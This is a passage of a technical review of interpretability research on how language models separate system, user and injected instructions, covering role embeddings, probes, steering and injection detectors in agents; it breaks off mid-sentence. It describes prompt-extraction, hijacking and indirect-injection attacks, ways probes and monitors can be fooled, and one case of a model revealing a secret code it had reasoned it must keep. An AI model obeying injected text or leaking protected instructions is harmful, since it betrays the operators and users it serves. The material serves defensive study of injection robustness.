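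The improved model then relied on closeness to the start of the prompt. In a password-checking test, it was fully accurate when the key instruction came first, but its accuracy fell below 50 percent when general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" came before that instruction. In another test, similar sentences did much less damage when they came after the instruction.

The extra sentences add meaning as well as distance, so Wang and colleagues also changed the distance alone. A transformer receives a position number for each token, and they increased these numbers for the key instruction without changing the text. The further these numbers placed the instruction from the start, the less the model treated it as privileged. This shows that position is a cause of the behaviour, which the system scores alone could not show, although it doesn't identify the layer at which the cue takes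 effect.

The researchers' remedy also uses position numbers. If the last system token has number k, the first user token gets

k + 1 + d

instead of k + 1, where d is a fixed gap of 256 or 512. The order within each message stays the same, and the gap marks the boundary. With the original training examples, this raised resistance to prompt extraction from 33 to 62 percent in Llama and from 70 to 92 percent in Gemma-2-9B. Resistance to hijacking rose only from 33 to 37 percent and from 37 to 50 percent, and Llama's resistance to one other attack fell from 90 to 85 percent. A clearer boundary helps, but the model still has to learn what the boundary means.

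### Writing the role into every token

Several designs give each token a permanent mark of its source, so that the model doesn't have to infer the role from distant tags. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) adds a learned role vector to each token's ordinary vector before the first layer:

h₀ = token vector + role vector

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) instead rotates the vectors of data tokens by 90 degrees. It splits each vector into pairs of numbers and replaces every pair (a, b) with (−b, a), which leaves the vector's length unchanged and adds no parameters. In both designs, the application has to label each token as instruction or data. It can usually do this, since a retrieved email, for example, is always data.

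Zverev and colleagues compared the two designs with an ordinary model that marks instructions and data with delimiters. They gave all versions the same fine-tuning, without examples of attacks. They then trained a probe at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B to classify tokens as instruction or data, using prompts in which individual words didn't reveal the answer.

In the ordinary model, the probe became reliable only after several layers. With added role vectors, its accuracy was 100 percent at the input but fell in later layers to about the ordinary model's level. With the rotation, accuracy was also 100 percent at the input and stayed the highest of all versions. Both methods guarantee the 100 percent at the input by construction, so only the later layers are informative. They show that a role signal at the input can fade but doesn't always.

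The rotation also affected what the model did. At layer 15, Zverev and colleagues found a direction that separates instructions from other text. In the ordinary model, 39 percent of the tokens in an injected instruction had a positive value along it, compared with 15 percent in ASIDE. When they gave the injected tokens unrotated vectors, like those of instructions, and changed nothing else, ASIDE followed the injected instruction almost twice as often. Because this experiment changes the role signal directly, it is stronger causal evidence than a correlation with probe scores. But it changes the input to the first layer, so it can't show which later layers use the signal.

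A model may follow instructions in data even when the data is clearly marked as data. Averaged over six models, ASIDE lowered the attack success rate from 14.7 to 4.9 percent on one set of indirect injections, but only from 45 to 36 percent on another. On the second set, the rate for Llama-2-7B rose from 45 to 50 percent. The models had a clear record of the source, but their fine-tuning included no attacks, so they had little training in what to do when data contains instructions.

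### Role signals in every layer

Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, suspected that a signal at the input weakens on its way through the network. Their design, AIR, therefore adds a role vector at every layer:

hₗ′ = hₗ + sₗ(role)

Each layer has its own set of vectors sₗ. In Llama-3.1-8B, these vectors add about 400,000 parameters, or 0.005 percent of the model. Kariyappa and Suh compared AIR to delimiters and to role vectors used only at the input, and trained all versions on examples of attacks.

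Handwritten attacks succeeded at most 1 percent of the time against any of the trained versions, too rarely to show a difference between the designs. A much stronger attack, which uses the model's weights to search for an effective string, did show one. In Llama-3.2-3B with ordinary fine-tuning, it succeeded 38 percent of the time against delimiters, 48 percent against role vectors at the input and 4 percent against AIR. The gap was much smaller in Llama-3.1-8B with preference training, in which the model learns to favour the correct response over the hijacked one. There the attack succeeded 4 percent of the time against role vectors at the input and 2.8 percent against AIR.

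These results fit the idea of a fading signal, as does the decline Zverev and colleagues measured for role vectors at the input. But Kariyappa and Suh compared attack success, not how readable the role was at each layer. Their design may also work better because each layer can learn the role vector that suits it, which could help even if the original signal did not fade.

A newer design also uses the role to restrict attention. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, argue that normalisation dilutes a role vector at the input as the token vectors grow during fine-tuning. They multiply the role vector by a learned factor to counteract this, and they add a term to the score that determines how strongly token i attends to token j:

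aᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d + B(rᵢ, rⱼ)

Here q and k are the vectors that attention normally compares, d is their dimension, and r is each token's source. All layers and heads share the table B. Its values are initially large and negative wherever user or assistant tokens attend to untrusted text, so the role affects attention in every layer, even if the residual stream does not preserve it. Zhang and colleagues report attack success near zero on four datasets.

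Their training examples make the task easier than it would be in practice, because they label only the injected instruction as untrusted and label the document around it as permitted context. In a real application, all that is known is that the whole document came from outside. If the application labels the whole document as untrusted, the same table also reduces attention to the harmless text that the user wants summarised.

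## Where is a conflict between the system prompt and the user settled?

Role tags matter most when two instructions contradict each other. If a company's system prompt asks for English and the user asks for French, the instruction hierarchy requires English. Researchers have measured how often models follow this rule, and in Llama-3.1-8B they have found layers from which they can predict the outcome before the answer begins, though it is harder to show that these layers determine it.

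### How often the system prompt wins

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six models from 2024 on pairs of conflicting instructions that a program can check, such as "at least 10 sentences" and "less than 5 sentences". They combined six pairs with 100 tasks and tried each instruction of a pair in the system prompt, which made 1,200 prompts. Given only one of the two instructions, the models complied 75 to 91 percent of the time. Given both, they followed the system prompt on average in only 10 percent (Llama-3.1-8B) to 46 percent (GPT-4o-mini) of cases. The larger GPT-4o did so in 41 percent. For most of these models, the default reading therefore favours the user.

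The outcome also depends on what the instructions ask for. When Geng and colleagues put both instructions in the user's message, all six models preferred lowercase to capitals and at least 10 sentences to fewer than 5. They differed on word count, with Qwen2.5-7B favouring answers under 50 words and Llama-3.1-8B favouring answers over 300. A model can therefore seem to obey the system prompt when it would have done the same thing anyway. This also makes probe results harder to interpret, because a probe can often predict the outcome just by detecting which instruction is in the system prompt.

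### The System Authority Delta

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, measured the effect of the system prompt itself. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions about language, format, tone and similar features, each with a program that checks which instruction an answer follows. Their System Authority Delta is

SAD = (share of answers that follow the system prompt) − (share that follow the first instruction when both are in the user's message)

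If a model follows the first of two instructions 40 percent of the time when both are in one message, but only 10 percent of the time when the first one moves to the system prompt, its SAD is −0.30. The subtraction removes the effect of order, and running every pair again with the two instructions swapped balances out any preference for one instruction over the other.

| Effect of the system prompt | Model | SAD |
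|---|---|---|
| Positive | Gemma-4-31B | +0.45 |
| Positive | gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 |
| Positive | Gemma-4-E4B | +0.19 |
| Close to none | Gemma-3-27B | +0.02 |
| Close to none | Gemma-4-E2B | −0.03 |
| Negative | Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 |
| Negative | Llama-3.3-70B | −0.26 |
| Negative | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.29 |

All eight models followed a single instruction at least 94 percent of the time, so the differences don't come from a lack of ability. As expected, SAD is close to zero for Gemma-3-27B, whose chat format has no separate system role and puts the system text in the user's message.

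A model may have a negative value because it more readily follows the instruction in the same message as the task, which in a conflict is the user's, rather than because it gives system text less weight. The groups also responded differently to wording. When the user's message told the model to disregard earlier instructions, both Llamas followed the system prompt at most 2 percent of the time, while the three models with a positive SAD showed no comparable drop. A system prompt that stressed its own authority raised compliance by 27 points in gpt-oss-20b and hardly at all in Llama-3.1-8B.

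### Do role tags leave a boundary after all?

These results contradict the strongest claim of Ye and colleagues, that no boundary between roles exists in the hidden states. The two conditions in the SAD contain the same instructions in the same order and differ mainly in the markers that divide them into two messages. In Gemma-4-31B, this difference raised the share of answers that followed the first instruction by 45 points. Since the model computes its answer from its hidden states, the markers must leave some trace there. The Llamas' negative values also suggest such a trace, because a model unaffected by the markers would score about zero.

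Both studies included gpt-oss-20b, and their measurements are compatible. Ye and colleagues tested the tags against conflicting style and position cues, and found that the tags had little influence on the role scores. Balp-Straffon and colleagues wrote both instructions in the same style, so fewer cues competed with the tags. A model can represent the tags weakly, learn to base its behaviour on that representation, and still misidentify the role when other cues conflict with the tags.

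Even Gemma-4-31B's preference for the system prompt weakened as the conversation grew longer. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) gave the model a system prompt that demanded English and a final user message that asked for French, with harmless conversation in between. Compliance with the system prompt fell from 61.7 percent after one inserted exchange to 0 after eight. The system prompt stayed at the start, so the position cue that Ye and colleagues found in gpt-oss-20b would not predict this decline. The growing distance between the system prompt and the answer is a more likely cause, though the inserted conversation may also have had an effect.

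### An early signal in Llama-3.1-8B

Zeng (2025) asked in *Who is In Charge?* at which layer the outcome becomes readable. Zeng expanded the dataset of Geng and colleagues to 120,000 prompts for Llama-3.1-8B. In some prompts, the system prompt conflicted with the user's message. In others, the user's message contained both instructions, which came from sources with different social authority, such as a CEO and an intern, or a majority and a minority.

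A probe at each layer predicted from the last prompt token whether the answer would follow the higher-ranking instruction, the lower-ranking one or neither. Its AUROC rose sharply through the early layers and levelled off near layer 10 of 32, a relative depth of 0.31. It exceeded 0.89 for every type of conflict and rose earliest for conflicts between the system prompt and the user. Zeng concludes that the decision forms early in the model.

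The score overstates how well the probe reads the outcome from the hidden state. Zeng pooled the three outcomes into one AUROC, so a probe can score well just by giving common outcomes a higher probability. If 70 percent of answers followed the user, 10 percent the system prompt and 20 percent neither, a probe that always output these frequencies, whatever the hidden state, would score 0.80. Outcomes are most lopsided in system-user conflicts, which could also explain why these conflicts seem easiest to read. The score's sharp rise with depth is better evidence, because the outcome frequencies are the same at every layer. But by layer 10 the probe could be detecting the kind of instruction rather than a decision.

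The probe directions for system-user conflicts were almost perpendicular to those for social authority, while the directions for the three kinds of social authority were similar to one another. The model may therefore handle system-user authority and social authority differently. But only the system-user prompts split the instructions across two messages, and a probe would also pick up this difference in format.

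### How each instruction contributes to the first word

Zeng then measured how much the tokens of each instruction add to the score of the first word of the answer. For token t and one attention head, the direct contribution is

cₜ = (attention to t) × (effect of the copied information on the word's score)

Adding these up over all heads, layers and tokens gives one total per instruction. In 25.6 percent of system-user prompts, the two totals had opposite signs, meaning one instruction made the word more likely and the other less likely. The system prompt had the larger total in only 10.9 percent of these cases. In conflicts between a majority and a minority, the totals had opposite signs in 16.4 percent of prompts, and the majority had the larger total in 71.7 percent of those.

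Zeng interprets opposing totals as a sign that the model has detected the conflict, and concludes that the model detects system-user conflicts more often but rarely resolves them correctly. This conclusion goes further than the method allows, because the totals are for the word the model is about to produce. If that word is French, the tokens in the instruction to use French will usually contribute most to it, so the 10.9 percent adds little to what the answers already show. When the instructions differ only in length, the first word may also fit both.

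The model obeyed social authority more strongly than the system prompt, so the study tried to use steering to transfer that stronger obedience to the system prompt, with unexpected results. The steering vector was the average output of the feed-forward block in layer 12 for majority-minority conflicts, minus the average for system-user conflicts. In one test, one role demanded fewer than 5 words and the other at least 30. Stronger steering shortened the answer regardless of which role had asked for brevity. In another test, it made the model write "like" 20 times when the system prompt asked for at least 10 uses, but 339 times when the system prompt asked for fewer than 2.

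Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction following in general, regardless of role. The cases show more clearly that the effect doesn't depend on role than that it strengthens instruction following. A random vector of the same length also shortened answers in one version of the word-count test, and much of the strongly steered text was incoherent, so some of the effect may come from steering disrupting the model. The evidence is also limited to a few case studies, with no measured rate of obedience.

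### Three probes that peak at three layers

Balp-Straffon and colleagues chose Llama-3.1-8B for their internal analysis because it followed the system prompt least often, in 10 percent of conflicts. They trained probes at the last prompt token to predict whether the model would follow the system prompt or the user. They used equal numbers of both outcomes, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

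| Probe | How it sets its direction | Best layer of 32 | Relative depth | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | μₛ − μᵤ | 14 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Mass-mean | Σ⁻¹(μₛ − μᵤ) | 26 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Logistic regression | Trained to separate the outcomes | 20 | 0.63 | 0.92 |

Here μₛ is the average hidden state before answers that follow the system prompt, and μᵤ is the average before answers that follow the user. The matrix Σ describes how hidden states vary within each outcome, and multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which they vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the outcome. For the same model, token and outcome, the peaks range from 0.44 to 0.81 of the depth, so the layer where the conflict is most readable depends heavily on the kind of probe.

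A classifier given only the pair of instructions, their order, and the style of wording in each message, without the hidden states, reached 0.80. The difference of means barely beats this, and the mass-mean probe beats it by 17 points. Even that margin may overstate the evidence that the probe reads a decision. The classifier adds up one weight per feature, so it can't represent a rule such as "obeys a system prompt that asks for lowercase, but not one that asks for capitals". A probe can use such combinations without reading a decision, because the hidden states contain the full text.

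The results for other models also suggest that the probes rely partly on the type of conflict. The best accuracy was 0.95 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.93 in gpt-oss-20b. But when Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained and tested a probe on a single category of instructions, accuracy averaged only 0.68 and 0.65. On a category it had not seen, accuracy fell to 0.50 and 0.56. Smaller training sets may explain some of the drop within categories, but the poor transfer is still hard to reconcile with one general signal for which side the model follows.

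### Directions that separate and directions that steer

To test whether any of these directions affects behaviour, Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12 on four of the 41 conflicts: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and "Hello" or "Greetings" as the first word. They counted only coherent answers, because strong steering can make a model repeat itself endlessly in a way that happens to satisfy a checker.

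Without steering, 13.2 percent of these answers followed the system prompt. The best direction was the average of four logistic regression probes, one per conflict:

v = (θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃ + θ₄) / ‖θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃ + θ₄‖

Adding seven times this vector to the hidden state raised compliance to 53.0 percent. At a strength of five, compliance was 39.5 percent with the average and 11 to 26 percent with each of the four probes alone. The mass-mean direction separated the two outcomes best at this layer, but steering along it raised compliance to only 15.6 percent and caused refusals and repetition.

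A direction can separate outcomes well without having much influence on them. A probe can use even a small difference if it is consistent, and the mass-mean method is designed to favour directions in which hidden states otherwise vary little. Later layers may hardly respond to such a direction. The three methods found almost unrelated directions in Llama, with an average cosine similarity of 0.02 between the difference of means and the mass-mean direction (1 would mean identical and 0 perpendicular). The steering tests did not include the difference of means, the most common way to build a steering vector, so it is unknown whether it would have worked better.

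The effect of the best direction was also uneven. For lists and greetings, the steered model mostly followed the system prompt whichever of the two instructions it contained, as expected of a direction for authority. For the other two conflicts, steering worked only when the system prompt contained one particular instruction of the pair. The model followed a system prompt asking for plain text in 85 percent of cases, but almost never followed one asking for JSON. There, the vector may push towards a style of answer rather than towards the system prompt. Some of the apparent successes with tense were false, because the checker counted answers in the future tense as present.

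Editing layer 12 can therefore change whether the model follows the system prompt or the user in some conflicts. Neither study patched one layer after another, as Minder and colleagues did for conflicts between memory and prompt, so neither shows where these conflicts are normally settled.

### Attention to the system prompt

A follow-up paper, *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), looks at the attention heads. It plots one conflict in which Llama-3.1-8B began its answer in French, as the user wanted. Attention from the last token concentrated on the user's instruction instead of the system prompt's, especially in the later layers.

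Their method, V-Steer, measures each head's direct contributions to the first word and selects the heads through which the user's instruction contributes more. In these heads, it rescales the vectors that carry information from each token, called value vectors:

head output = Σ (attention to t) × mₜ × (value vector of t)

The factor mₜ is 3.5 for the system prompt's instruction, 0.25 for the user's and 1 for all other tokens. On the conflicts from *Control Illusion*, these values raised compliance with the system prompt from 6.8 to 83.5 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 10.1 to 74.2 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. Changing the attention weights directly was less effective, reaching 58 to 79 percent across settings.

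Editing only the heads that V-Steer had not selected left compliance in Llama at 5.4 percent, while editing a random half of all heads raised it to 58.6 percent. The user's instruction therefore acts through particular heads, but probably through many of them. Telling the model that it must always follow the system prompt's instruction barely changed which heads favoured the user's instruction, and compliance rose only to 10.8 percent.

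The experimenter chooses which words V-Steer strengthens, so its success doesn't show that the model ranks the system and user roles anywhere. Zeng and colleagues used the same edit to make models follow an intern's instructions over a CEO's. The experiment shows how the instruction a model follows affects its answer, but not why the model follows that instruction. The method also failed on injected instructions in tool output, where Llama scored 0 on one benchmark both before and after the edit.

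### How many layers a system prompt changes

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, took a broader view, comparing 17 models with and without a system prompt. They measured the similarity of the hidden states at each layer by

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where X and Y contain the hidden states from the two runs. The value is 1 if the tokens keep the same relations to one another, even if all their vectors rotate together. Usama and Chang counted a layer as changed if the value fell below 0.95. By this measure, system prompts changed 3.6 percent of layers in the least affected model and 68.8 percent in the most affected. A probe could tell what type of system prompt was present with at least 85 percent accuracy at every layer of the 14 smaller models.

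The point of steepest change varied just as much, coming in the first 6 percent of the depth in Mistral-7B and the last 6 percent in OLMo-2-7B. In 16 of the 17 models, replacing the hidden states of the five most changed layers with those from a run without a system prompt affected the output more than replacing those of the five least changed layers. This test used only ten coding questions per model and measured how much of the answer looked like code.

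Across the 14 smaller models, prompts that assigned a persona changed 50 percent of layers on average, while safety prompts changed 7 percent. Usama and Chang infer that models register safety instructions without acting on them deeply. But their 100 questions covered general topics, so a safety prompt usually had no reason to change the answer, whereas a persona affects every answer. None of the questions contradicted the system prompt, so the study shows which layers a system prompt changes, but not where a conflict with the user is settled.

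### What "readable but loses" means

Balp-Straffon and colleagues describe the instruction hierarchy as a process that "can be readable even when it loses at the output layer". When the system prompt and the user conflict, Llama-3.1-8B follows the user nine times out of ten, but the hidden state before the answer distinguishes these cases from the rest. The hidden states can therefore carry a signal related to the conflict even when the model disobeys the system prompt, and steering at layer 12 sometimes reverses the outcome.

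The phrase also suggests a stronger claim, that the model recognises the system prompt's authority and then overrules it. The probes can't show this, because when the user wins, the correct probe output is "user", so the probe predicts the winner and doesn't detect a losing signal. The rival reading is that the probe only predicts the coming output. Balp-Straffon and colleagues expect to find a direction with high accuracy, because a model that produces both outcomes has to encode the difference.

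Two details of their results favour the rival reading. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe was most accurate at the last token of the finished answer, where it could detect what the model had written. In Qwen and gpt-oss-20b, probes trained and tested at the end of the system prompt were also accurate, although the model had not yet processed the user's message there. Those probes can't be detecting the result of a conflict, so they must rely on features of the system prompt that make one outcome more likely.

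A probe for which instruction should win would provide better evidence if it stayed correct when the model disobeyed that instruction. For facts, *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites similar work, in which probes recovered the right answer from models that then stated a wrong one.

The closest result for instructions is behavioural. Kariyappa and Suh asked Gemma-4-31B in a separate prompt whether the request for French conflicted with the system prompt. It recognised the conflict almost perfectly, even with eight inserted exchanges, a setting in which it never complied. The model can therefore identify the conflict when asked, but may not do so while answering the user.

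Newer models sometimes acknowledge the conflict in their written reasoning. Kariyappa and Suh classified failures by whether the reasoning missed an instruction, resolved the conflict wrongly, or reached the right decision that the answer then violated. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, failures on formatting rules shifted from wrong resolutions to missed instructions as conversations grew longer. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, most failures on safety rules occurred after the reasoning had reached the right decision. In one example from their tests, a model noted that it must not reveal a secret code, then revealed it while rewriting its system prompt as pseudocode.

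## At which layers does an injected instruction show?

A company and its customer are both entitled to instruct a chatbot, even if one outranks the other, but the author of a web page that the chatbot summarises is not. Many detectors therefore only check whether outside text contains an instruction, whether or not the model obeys it, rather than weigh one authority against another. Researchers have trained probes for this at many depths in more than a dozen open models. The probes work well in almost all of these models, but the best layer ranges from the second to the second-last.

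### Comparing hidden states before and after reading

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, built a detector called TaskTracker. They gave a model the user's task alone, then the same task with a retrieved paragraph, and took the difference between the two hidden states at the last token:

Δₗ = hₗ(task and paragraph) − hₗ(task)

The subtraction removes much of what is specific to the user's task, so the probe can also work for new tasks. Both prompts ended by asking the model to list everything it was about to do, a request intended to make the last token reflect the instructions received. In a preliminary test with Mistral 7B, single-layer probes worked equally well without this request.

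The probes learned to separate clean paragraphs from paragraphs with an inserted instruction. The inserted instructions were harmless in training, but the test also included malicious requests and jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training. In all six models, the best layer reached an AUROC of at least 0.99. In the five smaller models, the scores were 0.62 to 0.83 at the first layer, at least 0.95 at layer 7, and about 0.99 or more at layer 15. In Llama-3 70B, which has 80 layers, the score peaked at 0.994 and fell to 0.933 at the last layer.

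Layer 7 seems early enough for a monitor to act quickly, but the results differ on a harder test. Abdelnabi and colleagues took questions that the injections told the model to answer and wrote them into the clean paragraphs as ordinary prose, for example as something the reader might be wondering. The table shows the results for Phi-3 3.8B, whose 32 layers they number from 0.

| Clean paragraphs | Layer 0 | Layer 7 | Layer 15 | Layer 23 | Layer 31 |
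|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text (main test) | 0.724 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Text that mentions the same questions | 0.618 | 0.577 | 0.989 | 0.997 | 0.994 |

The probe at layer 7 could barely distinguish an order to answer a question from a passing mention of it, while the probe at layer 15 almost always could. The layer 7 probe had probably learned to recognise questions or a break in the text, which was enough for the main test. A probe trained on these harder examples might still find the distinction at layer 7, so this result doesn't show that the layer lacks it.

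Another test suggests that the signal depends on how the model has been told to treat the text, as well as on the text itself. Mixtral 8x7B had to summarise chat logs, which are full of instructions. Abdelnabi and colleagues used a second detector, which measures a learned distance between the model's states before and after reading. When the prompt only stated that the text was a conversation, the average distance was 1.15. When it firmly told the model to ignore any instructions in the logs, the distance fell to 0.54, about the same as for clean text.

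### The "injection-critical layer"

Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PIShield*, dropped the comparison and read only the hidden state at the final prompt token, which can include information from everything before it. They trained a linear classifier at each layer and kept the most accurate one on separate validation examples. They call that classifier's layer the injection-critical layer, although they chose it for classifier accuracy and did not test whether the model uses the information the classifier reads.

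The chosen layers were 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (relative depth 0.44), 34 of 80 in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (0.43) and 27 of 36 in Qwen3-4B-Instruct (0.75). On six clean datasets, the classifiers falsely flagged at most 5 percent of texts. On eight attack datasets, they missed at most 6 percent of injections, except that the 70B model's classifier missed 15 percent of those hidden in long stories.

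PIShield solves a simpler problem than TaskTracker. Its classifier receives only the outside text, not the user's task, and none of its clean training examples contained an instruction, not even an ordinary one such as a colleague's emailed request for a reply by Friday. It can therefore learn whether a text contains an instruction, but not whether the instruction departs from what the user wanted.

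Zou and colleagues argue that the last layer is a poor choice because it prepares the next token, which may obscure information about the rest of the prompt. The decline in Llama-3 70B fits this explanation, as does a smaller one in Llama-3 8B, from 0.994 at layer 23 to 0.972 at layer 31. But Mistral 7B still scored 0.999 at its last layer in the TaskTracker test, so models seem to differ in how much of this signal their later layers cancel.

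### Eight models as agents

Both studies used a single block of outside text, but an agent may call several tools before it encounters an injection. By then, the prompt also contains the agent's earlier actions and other tool output. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters.

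They used AgentDojo's simulated environments for banking, workplace messaging, travel planning and office work. Combining these with four system prompts and six attack templates gave 92 usable settings. They planned 61,608 runs for each of seven models and 14,796 for the largest model, Kimi-K3. Just before each of the agent's turns, they recorded the hidden states near the markers that open the assistant's message. They counted a turn as exposed if the latest tool output contained an injection, regardless of what the agent did next. Depending on the model, 13 to 23 percent of turns were exposed.

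Dong and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer on eight settings. Their strictest test used 16 settings whose environment, system prompt and attack template were all absent from training. Probes at the best layers reached AUROCs of 0.934 to 0.979, while random directions averaged 0.46 to 0.59.

| Model | Parameters | Best layer | Relative depth | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 2 of 32 | 0.06 | 0.934 |
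| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 18 of 64 | 0.28 | 0.936 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2 billion | 7 of 24 | 0.29 | 0.979 |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 38 of 78 | 0.49 | 0.948 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | 20 of 24 | 0.83 | 0.977 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 billion | 53 of 60 | 0.88 | 0.951 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 34 of 36 | 0.94 | 0.976 |
| Kimi-K3 | 2.8 trillion | 92 of 93 | 0.99 | 0.960 |

The depth of the peak shows no clear relation to model size. The three Qwen3.5 models peak earliest, but Qwen3-8B, from the same developer, peaks near the end. Kimi-K3's best layer is almost the last one, so final layers don't always lose the signal.

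Two of the four attack templates in the strict test were not entirely new, because they are shorter versions of a note in the training data that claims to come from the user. The other two have different wording. Without retraining, the Qwen3-8B probe also scored 0.965 on examples from two agent benchmarks other than AgentDojo.

### How precise are the best layers?

Dong and colleagues picked each best layer by its score on the strict test itself, so the best scores are slightly optimistic, and where many layers score almost the same, small differences decide which one comes first. In Qwen3-8B, layer 34 scored 0.976, but layer 4 already scored 0.948, and layers 12, 18 and 24 scored 0.966 to 0.972. (The probes for the four earlier layers were trained for ten passes over the data instead of five.) The relative depth of 0.94 in the table is therefore the highest point of a plateau that covers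 most of the network.

Qwen3.5-9B has a narrower range of good layers than Qwen3-8B. Dong and colleagues trained probes at four neighbouring tokens around the start of the assistant's turn and averaged the scores over all layers. The averages were 0.94 to 0.95 in Qwen3-8B but only 0.72 to 0.84 in Qwen3.5-9B, so the choice of layer matters much more in Qwen3.5-9B. The best layer in that model also depends on the token. It was layer 2 at one token (0.926) and layer 14 at the next (0.925).

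The best layer can also change with the test data. In Gemma-4-31B, layer 53 was best on the ordinary strict test, but when Dong and colleagues added a sentence to each injection telling the model not to register it, the best existing probe was at layer 7. A single layer number per model is a convenient setting for a detector, but it is weak evidence of where the model first recognises an injection.

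### Why the start of the assistant's turn?

Token position has a larger effect than layer in Qwen3-8B. The table gives the best strict-test score at each stage of the agent's turn.

| Where the probe reads | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of the assistant's turn | 0.973–0.980 | 0.925–0.944 |
| After the private reasoning | 0.935 | 0.837 |
| After the tool call | 0.794 | 0.712 |

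At the start of the turn, the model has read the whole tool output and has to produce its first token in response. The tokens there are also nearly the same in every prompt, so differences between their hidden states must come mostly from the preceding text. By the end of the tool call, the hidden state also has to represent the reasoning and action the model has written. Dong and colleagues don't test this explanation, but one of their results supports it. After the tool call, the best Qwen3.5-9B probe still reached 0.956 on its training data but only 0.712 on the strict test, apparently because it had learned features of particular tasks and actions that didn't carry over to new ones.

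The signal also weakens as more turns pass after the injection. In another experiment with Qwen3-8B, Dong and colleagues labelled a turn positive if an injection had appeared earlier in the run. The best layer was 11, and scores on the held-out sets were 0.87 to 0.93, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for the original label. A probe that reads the hidden state only once, several turns after a malicious email arrived, is more likely to miss the injection.

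### Can a base model recognise an injection?

Zou and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with its base model, the version before assistant training. Using several of the assistant's layers to detect injections gave both few false alarms and few misses, but no layer of the base model achieved this. They conclude that training on instructions is important for detecting injections.

Dong and colleagues found the opposite in two Qwen models. They fed the recorded agent runs to the base versions and trained new probes. For Qwen3-8B, probes scored 0.964 on the base version and 0.976 on the assistant version. For Qwen3.5-9B, they scored 0.945 on the base version and 0.934 on the assistant version.

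The two studies may disagree partly because they score their probes differently. AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks examples. If a probe gives every clean text in a new dataset a score of 0.6 and every injected one 0.9, its AUROC is a perfect 1, but with an alarm threshold of 0.5 it flags every clean text. Zou and colleagues counted errors at a threshold, on datasets that differed from the training data, so their probes had to produce scores at the right level as well as in the right order. For example, TaskTracker's AUROC exceeded 0.99 on its own test set, but in their test no single threshold gave low rates of both false alarms and missed injections on all their datasets.

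The input format may also have contributed. Dong and colleagues wrote the conversations for the base models as plain text with the speakers' names, ending in "ASSISTANT:". Zou and colleagues describe a chat template that presents the outside text as a user message. If they used it for the base model too, the final token was probably a marker that rarely or never appeared in that model's training data. The recorded runs also show how an assistant responds to requests, which may help a base model much as ten worked examples helped the one Minder and colleagues studied.

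Finally, the base models come from different developers and may have seen different amounts of instructions and dialogue in their training text. Neither study separates these causes. Computing the AUROC of the base Llama probes would show whether they rank injections correctly and fail only because of the threshold. The Qwen results show that the signal doesn't always require instruction training, but the Llama base model may still lack the signal.

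The best layer was 20 in both Qwen base models, but 34 in one assistant and 2 in the other. Further training may have moved the signal later in one model and earlier in the other, but the format changed as well. And when scores are nearly equal across many layers, as in Qwen3-8B, a shift of 14 layers can reflect a very small difference in scores.

### What might the probes be reading?

The probes may be detecting something other than the injection. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports that conversation statistics alone, mostly position, score 0.91 to 0.98 in this kind of evaluation.

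The probes don't depend entirely on particular English words. Dong and colleagues translated AgentDojo into Chinese and applied the English-trained Qwen3-8B probes to it. At layer 25, the score was 0.975 in English and 0.940 in Chinese. A probe trained in Chinese scored 0.953 on the English version. Considering both directions, transfer was strongest at layers 23 to 26, but transfer from English to Chinese was strongest at layer 2. This is surprising if early layers mainly represent the words themselves. The layer-2 probe may rely on something the two versions share, such as the structure of the tool output.

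To describe the signal in words, Dong and colleagues developed a method called Mind-Reader QA. It inserts a multiple-choice question at the start of the model's private reasoning. One option is a statement, such as "Prompt-injection risk is present", and the other is its negation. The probabilities that the model gives to the two letters measure its belief in the statement. A second question with the options swapped cancels any preference for a letter:

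s = ½ · [P(A when A is the statement) + P(B when B is the statement)]

They tested 128 statements, including 32 that had nothing to do with injections, and scored each by

explanation score = √(α · γ)

Here α is the absolute value of the rank correlation between the belief s and the probe's score. The factor γ measures how well the belief alone predicts exposure. It equals 2 · AUROC − 1, or 0 if the AUROC is below 0.5.

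In Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-27B, the highest-scoring statement was that a tool output contains a directive about how the model should respond. In gpt-oss-20b, it was that a tool result seems to contain malicious instructions. In Gemma-4-31B, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3, it was about the risk that injected instructions would affect the model's own next response. The general statement that an injection risk is present ranked between 3rd and 87th. Dong and colleagues conclude that the probes capture more than a general belief that an injection is present, and that the cues differ between models.

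The scores support this conclusion only weakly, because two measures that both detect exposure will correlate even if they have nothing else in common. If each separates exposed from unexposed turns perfectly and they are otherwise unrelated, their rank correlation is

3p(1 − p)

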